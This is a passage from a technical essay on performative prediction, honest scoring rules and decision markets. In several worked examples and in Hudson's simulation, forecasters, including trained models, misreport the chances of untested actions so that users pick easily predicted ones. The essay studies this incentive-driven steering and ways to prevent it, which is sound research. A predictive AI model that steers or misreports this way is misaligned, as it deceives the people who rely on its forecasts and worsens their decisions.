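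The line misses a second self-consistent forecast, 0.8, which would make the appeal twice as likely to succeed as 0.4 would. It also gives the wrong optimal forecast, because on the true map announcing 1 has a risk of 0.10, half the risk of announcing 0. Repeating the same two announcements for another thousand appeals would only make the newspaper more confident in the line.

A more cautious newspaper could assume only that the outcome never changes by more than the announcement does. Since announcing 0.6 gives 50%, announcing 0.9 would have to give between 20% and 80%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses such limits to bound the performance of models that nobody has deployed. These bounds can be wrong if the assumed limit is wrong. With the patron, for example, announcing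 0.9 gives 85%, which is outside the newspaper's range.

### Estimating the map and then optimising

Miller and colleagues' method extends the two-announcement approach to models with many parameters. It assumes that the map is a location family, meaning that the data equal a base value plus a shift proportional to the parameters:

z = z₀ + μθ.

The forecaster proceeds in three steps:

1. She deploys a series of randomly chosen models, records what follows each, and estimates μ by fitting a straight line in many dimensions.
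2. She repeatedly deploys the model whose parameters are all zero, which gives her a sample of z₀.
3. For any other θ, she simulates the data by adding her estimate of μθ to each recorded z₀. She then picks the θ with the lowest average loss.

The third step needs no deployments. Miller and colleagues prove that, when the loss is suitably smooth and the data has about as many dimensions as the model has parameters, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to d/Δ, where d is the number of parameters and Δ is how far the result may fall short of the optimum. General methods that assume no such structure need about d²/Δ² samples. Ignoring constants, ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01 would require a thousand samples under Miller and colleagues' result and a million with general methods.

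In a location family, the zero model influences no one. This is harmless for some software, but a location family fitted to announcements would equate R(0) with the outcome when nothing is announced.

A location-scale family also lets the model change how spread out the data are. Suppose a price averages 10 whatever the forecast, but its standard deviation equals the forecast. The stable forecast is 10, while the optimal one under squared error is 5, because a lower forecast makes the price vary less. Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk can be bowl-shaped for such families however strongly the forecast influences the outcome, but their guarantee for the three-step method covers only location families. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Cyffers and colleagues later generalised the approach to any map that transforms a fixed base sample.

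Izzo and colleagues proposed a method at about the same time that improves the model by small steps. It assumes that the forecaster knows the general form of the data's distribution, such as a bell curve, and can estimate from a sample the quantities f(θ) that depend on her model, such as its average. She then computes the performative gradient, the direction in which the performative risk rises fastest:

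E[ ∂ℓ/∂θ + ℓ · (∂f/∂θ) · ∂ log p(z; w)/∂w ], evaluated at w = f(θ),

where p is the density of the data. The first term is the ordinary one, which treats the data as fixed. The other accounts for how the data move when the model changes.

For the newspaper, f is the appeal's chance of success. At p = 0.4 the ordinary term is zero, so retraining stops there. The other term is the slope of the map, 0.5, times the rise in squared error for each unit rise in the appeal's chance, (1 − p)² − p² = 0.2. The gradient is therefore 0.1, so a newspaper that wanted only to reduce its error would lower its forecast. If it kept following the gradient, its forecast would fall to 0, and it would never find the patron above 0.7.

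These methods also have to give people time to react. Suppose each month a fifth of the donors who haven't yet noticed the newspaper's new forecasts begin to respond to them. The measured slope would be 0.1 after one month and 0.47 after a year, instead of 0.5. Izzo and colleagues later extended their gradient method to gradual reactions, with guarantees that depend on the number of deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when people take years to adapt and the forecaster has to learn from real deployments.

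### When the assumed shape is wrong

Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, asked whether a map of the wrong shape can still be useful. In their method, the forecaster deploys models spread over a wide range, picks the member of some family of possible maps that best fits the results, and then chooses the best model as if that map were true. They prove that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most

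2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models, between the true risk and the risk under the map that the method would learn from unlimited data. The statistical error comes from limited data. The factor of 2 arises because the forecaster may underestimate the risk of the model she picks and overestimate the risk of the best one.

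The statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of data points, so four times as much data halves it. A method that assumes almost nothing about the map has no misspecification error but can learn extremely slowly. For one such method, with nine parameters, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. A wrong model of the map can therefore have a smaller total error until there is a very large amount of data.

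One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. When the forecast is θ, the chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², but the forecaster fits the simpler formula 0.5 + βθ. If μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, unlimited data give β = 0.25, and the best forecast under the fitted formula is 0.75, while the best forecast for the actual coin is 1. The mistake raises the expected squared error only slightly, from 0.200 to 0.219.

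The newspaper with the patron can also do well with the wrong shape if it tries announcements from the whole range between 0 and 1. The best-fitting line is then about 0.13 + 0.75p. Minimising the squared error on this line leads to an announcement of 1, which is the right answer even though the line has no jump. But the line has a self-consistent forecast of 0.54, while the true ones are 0.4 and 0.8. Announcing 0.54 would actually give the appeal a 47% chance. Lin and Zrnic's guarantee covers the performance of the model that the forecaster ends up choosing. Publishing the map is more demanding because every row has to be right.

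The choice of family can also settle a disputed question before any data arrive. Lin and Zrnic suggest modelling self-fulfilling predictions as a blend:

outcome = (1 − β) × baseline + β × prediction.

For any β below 1, the self-consistent forecast in this family equals the baseline, so the no-influence forecast always comes true. If the charity's chance is 30% when the newspaper prints nothing, the blend gives a self-consistent forecast of 30%, although the correct one is 40%. A researcher who used this family would find no difference between the self-consistent and no-influence forecasts, because the formula makes them equal.

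### Learning how people choose

In *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025) assume that a model affects the data only through a limited set of actions that people take. The forecaster then needs to learn only how many people take each action under each model, and does not have to assume a formula for how they react.

The main example is an employer who hires everyone who scores above a pass mark on a test. Workers know the pass mark and decide whether to pay for training. Suppose the job is worth $20,000 to a worker. At one pass mark, 80% of trained workers and 30% of untrained workers would pass. Training raises a worker's chance of getting the job by 50 percentage points, so it is worth $10,000. If 40% of workers train, the employer can infer that training costs $10,000 or less for 40% of workers. At another pass mark,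 the difference is 20 points, so training is worth $4,000, and 15% train.

These are two points on the curve that shows what share of workers can train for a given cost or less. The curve never falls, so if a third pass mark makes training worth $7,000, between 15% and 40% of workers will train, whatever the curve's shape. If training is worth more than $10,000, the employer knows only that at least 40% will train. Trying more pass marks would fill in the curve without the employer having to assume a formula for it.

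The method doesn't require workers to calculate costs and benefits. Bracale and colleagues prove that random costs can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in which more people take an action as its advantage over the alternatives grows. Their procedure alternates between exploring and using the current estimate of the map, in episodes that are each twice as long as the last. If the error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√M over M rounds, the average loss from not using the best model from the start falls roughly in proportion to M^(−1/3), so eight times as many rounds roughly halves it.

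Bracale and colleagues' main assumption closely resembles what Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. Their method estimates how often people take each action after each announcement, which is the part of the response map that a conditional forecast leaves out. In Hudson's intensive care unit, 90% of patients die without extra care and 20% die with it. If the hospital learned the share q(p) of patients who get extra care after a prediction p, it could publish the death rate as R(p) = 0.9 − 0.7q(p).

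### Learning from past predictions

Experiments with pass marks or forecasts are often costly, so it would be convenient to learn the map from the records of a model already in use. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues investigate when this is possible. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that it is difficult because one model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, so the records don't show what would have happened with a different prediction.

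Some US school districts, for example, predict which pupils will graduate and give extra help to those at risk. Suppose a district's prediction ŷ equals a pupil's past grades x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the records show a graduation rate of 0.4 + 0.4x. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly, but they imply different chances of graduating for a pupil with grades of 0.8 who gets a prediction of 0.3 from a new model.

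| Explanation | Chance of graduating | This pupil |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predictions have no effect | 0.4 + 0.4x | 72% |
| Low predictions bring help | 0.4 + 0.6x − 0.2ŷ | 82% |
| Low predictions discourage pupils | 0.4 + 0.2x + 0.2ŷ | 62% |

The records lack coverage, meaning they don't include enough different predictions for similar people. Records of a million more pupils would not help, because ŷ would equal x for all of them.

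Adding a little randomness to each prediction would solve this. The district could randomly raise or lower each prediction by 0.1. If either of the last two explanations were right, the two groups' graduation rates would then differ by 4 percentage points. With a thousand pupils in each group, the standard error would be about 2 points, so the district could just about detect the difference. A model that only labels pupils "at risk" or "not at risk" provides some of this variation without an experiment, because pupils just above and just below the cut-off are almost alike but get different labels. Comparing them shows the label's effect near the cut-off, but not the effect it would have on a pupil with excellent grades.

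The map is fairly simple when each prediction affects only the person it concerns. If the outcome and the prediction are both yes-or-no, the map consists of the chance of the outcome after a "yes" prediction and the chance after a "no" prediction, for each kind of person. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, Kim and Perdomo show how to learn such a map and then construct the best predictions directly from it. Someone with a different loss function can reuse the map without retraining, provided it is accurate for the cases that matter under the new loss. Traffic forecasts don't fit this simple case, because a driver's journey time depends on what the app told everyone else.

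### What earlier data can't show

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies forecasters who have data only from before they deploy anything. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard under which a learner with enough data will very probably choose a rule close to the best available.

Kirev and colleagues assume that a prediction changes the chance of an outcome linearly. If P was the chance before deployment, it becomes a₁P + a₂ after a prediction of "yes" and a₃P + a₄ after "no". A forecaster who knows these four constants can estimate the performative risk of any rule from her old data. They prove that any set of rules that is learnable when predictions have no influence remains learnable in this case.

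The result changes if she knows only a range for each constant. Let ε be the total width of the four ranges. If she uses the midpoint of each range, her risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at most ε plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the data grow. But for any method, there is some situation where its risk exceeds the lowest possible by at least ε/4 with probability at least one half. If the widths add up to 0.2, that is an extra error rate of at least 5 percentage points, however much data she has.

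One of their examples, in which a gloomy diagnosis makes a patient worse, shows why. Let the chance that the disease progresses be P after a hopeful diagnosis and (1 − a)P + a after a gloomy one. For patients with P = 0.45, a hopeful diagnosis is wrong 45% of the time. A gloomy one is wrong 55% of the time if a = 0, but only 38.5% of the time if a = 0.3. A clinic that knows only that a is between 0 and 0.3 can't tell which diagnosis would be right more often. Its old records contain no patients who reacted to the diagnosis, so adding more of them is no help. (If a is large, the clinic minimises its errors by making patients ill, which is another case of steering.)

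The limit applies to data from before deployment. If the clinic assigned diagnoses to some patients at random and followed them up, it could narrow the range for a, but few ethics committees would allow this.

### Retraining a conditional forecast

Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who makes a conditional forecast can avoid most of this work. Their Theorem 6 has four conditions:

- The target is forecast-invariant.
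- Every action has some chance of occurring, whatever the forecast.
- The forecaster's family of models includes the truth.
- She fits the model using a measure of distance between forecast and outcome that comes from a strictly proper scoring rule, one for which honesty is the only way to get the best expected score.

Retraining once then gives a correct forecast that is both stable and optimal.

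Suppose the intensive care unit starts with a bad conditional forecast, a 60% risk of death without extra care and 50% with it. Staff see these numbers and give extra care to some patients but not others. The hospital retrains its model on the records of both groups and publishes the true risks, 90% and 20%. Staff may now give extra care to far more patients, but the death rate in each group stays the same, so retraining again doesn't change the forecast.

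The theorem can guarantee a forecast that is both stable and optimal because it uses a different measure of risk. The newspaper's squared error had two terms, (p − R(p))² for being wrong and R(p)(1 − R(p)) for the event being hard to predict. Boeken and colleagues measure risk by the first term alone. By that measure, the newspaper's best announcement is 0.4, which has zero risk, so the newspaper gains nothing by steering the appeal towards failure.

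The condition that every action has some chance of occurring is hard to meet in practice, because a hospital that believes its forecast will want to give extra care to everyone it can. If only 10 patients in 1,000 go without extra care, the estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and if none do, the records contain no data to estimate it from. The forecast therefore becomes harder to update as more people follow it.

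### Real deployments and simulated ones

Nearly all experiments in this field use simulated reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that built a distribution map by deploying many models and recording the data each one produced. Such a study would be expensive and in some cases unethical. It would cover only the models the researchers tried, and anyone who later wanted to test a different type of model would have to start again. Most researchers therefore generate artificial data, or take real records and add a formula for how people react.

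Miller and colleagues tested their method on a simulator of borrowers who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model. The method needed a few thousand samples, while a general-purpose method was still improving after a million. But the simulated borrowers reacted according to a location family, the kind of map the method assumes. Lin and Zrnic made a harder test by adding a curve to the true map and fitting a straight line. Their method quickly levelled off somewhat short of the best performance, as their theory predicts.

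Kirev and colleagues used real records of credit and of incomes in California, and simulated the effect of predictions on them. Their method accounted for this effect and beat one that ignored it. Its accuracy came close to 100% where the simulated effect was strongest, because predictions there were self-fulfilling. They also found that repeated retraining reached the best model under one set of constants but alternated between two models under another, even though it used the correct map.

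These experiments show that the methods can recover a map the researchers wrote themselves. They provide little evidence about whether real reactions are linear, how often they jump, or how long they take. A few studies of predictions that affect the outcome but not people's recorded characteristics use real data, but Kehrenberg and colleagues note that those datasets aren't public. Naito and Shirado's game gave two rough points on a real response map, but each player received a separate prediction.

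A forecast for a whole country reaches everyone at once and produces one outcome, so an election forecaster would need two similar elections to get even two comparable data points.

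## Honest reports about announcements that are never made

Even if a forecaster has learned the whole response map, her readers need a reason to believe what she publishes. If she makes one announcement, the outcome can test only the row for that announcement. Conditional forecasts have the same problem, because once somebody takes an action, the forecasts for the other actions can't be tested. A proper scoring rule compares the report with the outcome, so it can't penalise errors in the untested rows. The forecaster's report also helps determine which row is tested.

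### A lie that pays

A company can launch a product under plan A, which has a 60% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 10% chance. Only its forecaster knows these chances. The company asks her for both, chooses the plan with the higher reported chance, and charges her the squared error of her forecast for that plan.

| Report for A | Report for B | Plan taken | True chance of success | Expected loss |
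|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.09 |

If she is honest, her expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 5% for plan A, the company takes plan B and her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The company never tries plan A, so no outcome exposes the lie. After a hundred such launches, she would have an excellent record, with a forecast of 10% each time and about ten successes.

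She lies because failure under plan B is easy to predict. As with the founder's oracle, the expected loss from an honest forecast is higher the closer the true chance is to 50%. If plan A had a 95% chance of success, her expected loss from honesty would be only 0.05 and she would have no reason to lie. Her lie has to understate plan A's chance of success rather than overstate plan B's. If she reported 61% for plan B, the company would test that forecast by carrying out the plan, and her expected loss would be 0.35.

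The intensive care unit has the same problem. There, the true risk of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Hudson points out that a predictor rewarded for accuracy does best to report the first risk truthfully but put the second above 90%. Staff then withhold the care. The predictor still affects their decision, even though its forecasts are conditional on that decision.

### Why a different formula doesn't help

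Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that squared error shares this fault with every other symmetric scoring rule. Symmetric rules treat all outcomes alike, so the user doesn't have to say which ones she prefers. If she always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric rule can reliably make a single forecaster honest about that action.

To see why, suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. Under any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest when the chance is 50% and rises towards 0% and 100%. She therefore expects a higher score if the user takes the worse action, and she can make that happen by reporting 20% for the better one. Under the logarithmic rule, where her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, she expects −0.69 if she is honest and −0.56 if she lies.

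In these examples the forecaster at least tells the truth in the row that the outcome tests. She may not do so when users choose in other ways. Suppose a charity funds a new project if its reported chance of success is at least 20%, and otherwise repeats an old project that has a 50% chance. The new project really has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports honestly, the charity repeats the old project and her expected loss is 0.25. If she reports 20% for the new project, the charity funds it and her expected loss is 0.10, including a 0.01 penalty for the false report. Theorem 2 of Boeken and colleagues shows that for any ordinary scoring rule that meets a mild condition, some way of choosing between actions rewards a false report like this one. This holds even when the target is forecast-invariant, and even when the user gives every action some chance of being chosen.

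### Giving every action a chance

Randomness can still help if the payments take account of it. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), divide each score by the probability of the action that the user took. Suppose the company takes the better-looking plan nine times in ten and the other plan one time in ten. The honest forecaster's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.24 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.33.

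The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by making one plan more likely than the other. If she reports 5% for plan A, the expected error in that row rises from 0.24 to 0.54 and her total rises to 0.63. She now has a reason to be honest in both rows.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a payment formula can make honest reporting strictly best only if the user has some chance of taking each action. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the user will never take, both expect the same payment for any given report, because the payment can't depend on an outcome that never occurs. No formula can therefore make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief.

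To get honest reports, the company sometimes takes the worse plan, which lowers its success rate from 60% to 55%. It could take the worse plan only one time in a thousand, but then it would have to multiply the score for that plan by a thousand. If plan B then succeeded, a loss of 0.81 would become 810. In the markets that Chen and colleagues study, the organiser's possible loss grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

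Some users can't randomise their decisions. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to an action they think is terrible, and may not know the exact probabilities the formula needs. A minister, for example, can't say that there was a 3% chance he would close the schools. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of a proxy, a related quantity that can stand in for the outcome nobody will observe. The user can then take the action that looks best, though she depends on how well the proxy tracks what she cares about.

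### Paying for success

The company could instead give the forecaster a stake in the launch. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows that only payments of this kind reliably produce an honest recommendation from a single expert when the user always follows it.

Suppose a whole share pays $1 if the launch succeeds. The company sells the share in tiny slices, with the price per whole share rising steadily from $0 for the first slice to $1 for the last. A forecaster who recommends plan A buys until the price reaches 60 cents, because until then each slice is worth more than it costs. Her purchases show that she puts the chance of success at 60%, and her expected profit is 18 cents. If she recommended plan B, she would stop at 10 cents and expect a profit of half a cent.

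Her payment is half a dollar for success minus half the squared error of her forecast. This is an accuracy score plus a bonus for success, and the bonus outweighs what she could gain from an easier prediction. The 2010 result doesn't apply because the payment isn't symmetric.

However, it gives her no reason to be honest about plan B. She could report any chance below 60% for it and earn the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such payments can strictly reward honesty only about the recommendation and the expected value of the recommended action. They can't reward her for describing how widely the company's profits might vary, because in some cases that reward would lead her to recommend an action with predictable profits.

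Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that the user can get slightly more information if she knows in advance that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. She can then pay the forecaster for the value achieved and add an accuracy bonus worth at most Δ. The bonus is too small to make a worse action attractive, but large enough to make the forecaster report the full range of probabilities for the action taken.

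All these payments require the user to put a value on every outcome. This may be easy for a company that wants profit, but harder for a ministry whose officials disagree about whom to train, and harder still for a newspaper whose readers support different candidates. The payments also give the forecaster a preference about what happens, which designers of oracles hoped to avoid.

### Why accuracy pay misses the self-consistent forecast

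A forecaster who publishes a single number also has a reason to make the world predictable. The newspaper in the charity example minimised its squared error by announcing 0, although only 0.4 was self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring announcement usually differs from any self-consistent one. For a smooth map drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability is zero that the best-scoring announcement between 0 and 1 is self-consistent.

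Under squared error, for example, if the newspaper moves its announcement slightly away from a self-consistent forecast p, the penalty for being wrong is tiny because it grows with the square of the gap. But the move also changes how hard the event is to predict, at a rate of R′(p)(1 − 2p), where R′(p) is the slope of the map. This rate is zero only if the map is flat at p or p is one half. Otherwise, the newspaper can reduce its expected error by moving slightly in one direction.

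The same paper shows that, for a yes-or-no event and squared error, the gap between such a forecaster's best-scoring announcement and the truth is at most the steepest slope of the map times the announcement's distance from one half. With a slope of 0.5, the gap can't exceed 25 percentage points, and the newspaper's gap was 20 points. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues collected results for 948 random linear maps. The average error, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors across the outcomes, was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was at least 0.138.

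For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues also construct scoring rules that make the error as small as the user likes, provided she knows a limit on the slope. These rules need very uneven stakes. The same small mistake might cost a forecaster millions of dollars near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee is uneven in a similar way. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has little influence, the unavoidable error is at least roughly proportional to that influence.

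### Charging only for avoidable error

Boeken and colleagues' Theorem 5 turns their measure of risk into a payment that gives the forecaster no reason to favor events that are easier to predict. If the true chance is q and the forecast is p, she pays only (p − q)², the avoidable part of her squared error.

The user doesn't know q but can estimate this charge without bias if at least two independent cases follow the same forecast. Suppose the company makes two launches under plan A after a forecast of 60%. The forecaster pays 0.16 if both succeed and 0.36 if neither does, and receives 0.24 if exactly one does. If the true chance is 60%, these outcomes have probabilities of 36%, 16% and 48%, so she pays nothing on average. If she had forecast 50% with the same true chance, she would have paid 0.01 on average, which is (0.5 − 0.6)².

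The method also works for a single forecast that affects its own outcome. The average penalty is zero for every self-consistent forecast and positive for every other forecast, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. A hospital could use the method on thousands of patients, but an election forecaster couldn't use it because each announcement has only one outcome.

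The method does less to encourage honesty about an untested branch. It removes the forecaster's reason to lie but doesn't give her a reason to tell the truth. If she reports a false 5% for plan A and a correct 10% for plan B, the company takes plan B and she loses nothing on average, just as she would if both forecasts were honest.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and pay each one her own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster who steers the user towards an easy prediction raises everyone's score equally, so she gains nothing.

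Suppose the company asks two forecasters, Xenia and Yusuf, who both know the true chances. For each plan it believes the more favourable report, and then it takes the plan that looks better. If both are honest, they have the same expected loss and each earns zero. If Xenia reports 5% for plan A and Yusuf honestly reports 60%, the company believes Yusuf and takes plan A anyway. Her expected loss is 0.54 and his is 0.24, so she pays him 0.30.

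They can't sustain a shared lie either. Suppose they both report 5% for plan A, so the company takes plan B. Each earns zero, but Yusuf could switch to 60%, make the company take plan A, and collect 0.30 from Xenia. Now suppose they both report 70% for plan B. If Yusuf switched to 10%, the company would still take plan B because it believes Xenia's higher number, and he would collect 0.36.

Hudson's Theorem 2 generalises this. When two or more forecasters know the truth, the company takes its preferred action in every equilibrium, and every forecaster reports honestly about that action. An equilibrium is a situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing only her own report. The company doesn't have to randomise or put a value on outcomes. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric payment rules, only this zero-sum form can work, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely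 to arise by accident.

The untested branch is still loose. Once the company is going to take plan A, Xenia could report anything below 60% for plan B without losing money. Hudson offers two ways to tighten this:

- **Limited randomness.** The user randomises only among actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Under suitable conditions the forecasters are then honest about all of those, and she never has to risk a catastrophic action.
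- **Testing disagreements.** The user takes an action about which the forecasters disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Honesty about every action is then the only equilibrium. In practice, forecasters nearly always disagree slightly, and then the user's choice has nothing to do with what she wants.

Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user favoured actions with better predicted results. The training deliberately let the models learn how their predictions changed the user's choice. Some models trained alone, some against an identical copy, and some against a slightly different version of themselves, made by randomly switching off parts of the network.

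The models that trained alone became the most accurate about the action taken, because they had steered the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With either kind of joint scoring, both measures of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Hudson also ran an experiment on models that had already learned to steer. Training against a slightly different version removed the steering faster and more completely than training that ignored the effect of predictions on the choice.

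Every action in the main experiment had some chance of being chosen, so the experiment didn't cover the case where an action is certain not to be chosen. But the results changed little when Hudson gave actions that looked worse than the median no chance of being chosen.

Private information is the main unsolved problem. Suppose Yusuf knows nothing and reports 50% for everything, and the company averages the two reports. His expected loss is 0.25 whatever the company does, so subtracting it no longer cancels Xenia's gain from an easy prediction. If she is honest, the company takes plan A and she earns 0.01. If she instead reports 5% for plan A, the average is 27.5% for plan A and 30% for plan B, so the company takes plan B and she earns 0.16.

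A developer can avoid unequal knowledge by having a model compete against a copy of itself. However, if the model expected its copy to match every report, it would expect to score zero whatever it reported, so it would have no incentive to be honest.

### Decision markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which have a separate market for each possible action. After trading closes, the decision maker takes the action whose market has the best price and cancels all trades in the other markets.

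Cancelling trades causes the same problem as in the worked example. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire one of two developers. Market prices imply a 60% chance that Ann would finish on time and an 80% chance that Bob would. A trader agrees about Bob but thinks Ann's chance is 70%. She can profit from this only if the manager hires Ann, so she sells Bob's contracts until his price falls below 70 cents. The manager then hires Ann and cancels the trades on Bob, so the trader loses no money by betting against her own belief about him.

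Paying traders for the project's success would prevent this, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the result would hardly resemble a market. In general, the organiser could not let any trader profit if the project failed, so traders could not bet against it. The organiser also could not pay traders according to how far they moved the forecast towards the truth.

A dispute in 2025 concerned what prices in decision markets mean even if every trader is honest. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argued that the prices are conditional probabilities and don't show what an action causes. Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets. For example, honest traders would expect higher inflation in years with a high interest rate, because the central bank raises its rate when it sees an oil shock coming. A government that mistook the traders' prices for the effects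 of the rate would order low rates to reduce inflation, and inflation would rise.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* had already made this argument in 2015. It described an imaginary market that put the chance of a nuclear attack at one in three if Hillary Clinton became president, although her election would do nothing to cause one.

Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that markets can avoid the problem if their prices are conditional on random decisions. If the bank chose its rate at random in some years, and traders' contracts counted only in those years, the prices would show the true effects, which are inflation of 2.5% with a high rate and 4.5% with a low one. Defenders of decision markets also argue that prices only have to rank the options correctly. Prices often will, but in the central bank's case they rank the options in the wrong order.

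The bank's knowledge of oil prices comes from outside the market, but *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem can also arise inside it. For example, a trader might give an untried project a 50% chance of success but know it will go ahead only if other traders have good news about it. A contract that counts only if the project goes ahead could be worth 80 cents to her, so her bid would make the project look better than she thinks it is.

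Dynomight is right about what the prices measure, and Hanson is right that random decisions would fix them. But Chen and colleagues proposed the same remedy, and it has the same drawbacks. How minor the flaw is depends on who has to randomise. A company with 1,000 similar decisions could decide one of them by lottery and cancel the trades on the other 999. A central bank makes few decisions, and each affects the whole economy.

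### From a few actions to a whole curve

Each row of a response map is an announcement, and there can be infinitely many rows. Random choice, proxies and joint scoring give the forecaster reasons to be honest about different rows, so they aren't interchangeable for someone who wants the whole map. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats them as interchangeable ways to grade advice against an outcome that the advice can't distort.

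Random choice also works here in principle. If the newspaper announced a random whole percentage from 0 to 100 for one charity appeal in ten, each percentage would come up about once in a thousand appeals, so the newspaper would have to multiply the scores from those tests by about a thousand. If it could announce any number in that range, it would divide the scores by a probability density instead, and the weights and probabilities would still cancel on average.

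Making an assumption about the map's shape makes this much easier. If the map is a straight line, two honest rows are enough to determine all of it, so the newspaper can choose at random between announcing 0.2 and 0.6 and double the scores. But an expert who knew about the rich patron would then have no reason to mention him.

Selling shares in the outcome works however many announcements are possible, because only the one that the forecaster makes affects her pay. She would announce whatever number produced the most valuable outcome. If her shares paid out when the party went ahead, she would announce that everyone would come. The hosts might like that outcome, but she would have chosen it for them, and her pay would give her no reason to be honest about the rest of the map.

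Penalizing only avoidable error applies fully to a forecaster who publishes one self-consistent number, since that number can be anywhere between 0 and 1. For conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues assume a set of separate actions and leave the continuous case open. Their estimates need at least two outcomes after the same announcement, so a newspaper would have to round its forecasts.

Hudson's theorems also assume a finite list, but the list can be very long. The user can split it in half, ask which half leads to the better result, and repeat with that half. This finds the user's favourite of 1,024 announcements in ten comparisons, or in one if another predictor first guesses the answer. It doesn't reveal the rest of the curve.

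Testing forecasters' disagreements comes closest to checking a whole map. Two forecasters could each submit a complete map, and the newspaper could announce the number at which the maps differ most. A forecaster who invented part of her map would risk having that part tested. But if two honest forecasters had slightly different estimates, the newspaper would still have to announce the number at which they differed most, whether or not anyone wanted that announcement. Elections would also test only one such number every few years.

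## Whether publishing the map changes the map

Suppose the newspaper has an accurate map for its charity appeals, R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and prints it on the front page. Donors used to see only the forecast. Now a donor who sees a forecast of 70% can look up the map's entry for 0.7, which is 55%. If she believes the map, she responds to 55% instead of 70%. If all donors do the same, a forecast of 0.7 gives the appeal a chance of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 47.5%, so the map's entry of 55% is no longer correct.

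The second-order response, T, is a function that takes any published map M to the map that holds once people have read M. For these donors, T(M)(p) = 0.2 + 0.5 × M(p) for each forecast p, so publishing R leads to the map 0.3 + 0.25p. A map is self-consistent if T(M) = M, meaning it is still true after people have read it.

If the newspaper keeps printing corrected maps, the slope halves each time and the curve approaches a flat line at 0.4. This line is the only self-consistent map. It gives the appeal a 40% chance whatever the newspaper forecasts, and it is accurate because donors who know the map no longer respond to the forecast. The map then contains only one number, which is the self-consistent forecast the newspaper could have announced at the start.

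### When the map stays true

Publishing a map doesn't change it if the people it describes respond only to the later forecast. Then T(M) = R for every M, so R is the only self-consistent map. This may hold for a map that a bank sends only to its regulator, or for one in a technical appendix that no donor opens. But the map in the appendix may stop being true if a journalist finds it and writes about it.

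A conditional forecast can stay true even if everyone reads it and acts on it. Boeken and colleagues' definition of a correct conditional forecast already implies T(M) = M, meaning that the table M is still correct after it is published. Their Theorem 1 shows that if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action in the table, T gives the same table whatever anyone publishes.

Publication can still change which action people take. If staff in the intensive care unit have been giving extra care to half the patients, publishing the two risks (90% without extra care and 20% with it) could lead them to give it to everyone. Hudson calls this remaining influence "a new type of performativity".

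If a hospital published both the conditional forecast and a response map for the same unit, the forecast would make the map false, because the map depends on how many patients get extra care after each prediction. Staff who had read the two risks would no longer wait for a prediction above 70% before giving extra care, so every patient would get it whatever the prediction.

The protection disappears if people also respond directly to the numbers in the table, as firms did when they took their expected inflation from the high-rate row.

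### The bridge with two kinds of driver

Whether a self-consistent map exists can depend on how many people read it, as this example with invented numbers shows. A share s of drivers look up the map's entry for the announced forecast and believe the entry. The rest have never seen the map and believe the forecast. Every driver takes the bridge only if she expects fewer than half of all drivers to take it. A forecast is "low" if it is below half and "high" otherwise.

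| Forecast | Entry in the map | Traffic if 30% use the map | Traffic if 60% use the map |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Low | Below half | 100% | 100% |
| Low | Half or more | 70% | 40% |
| High | Below half | 30% | 60% |
| High | Half or more | 0% | 0% |

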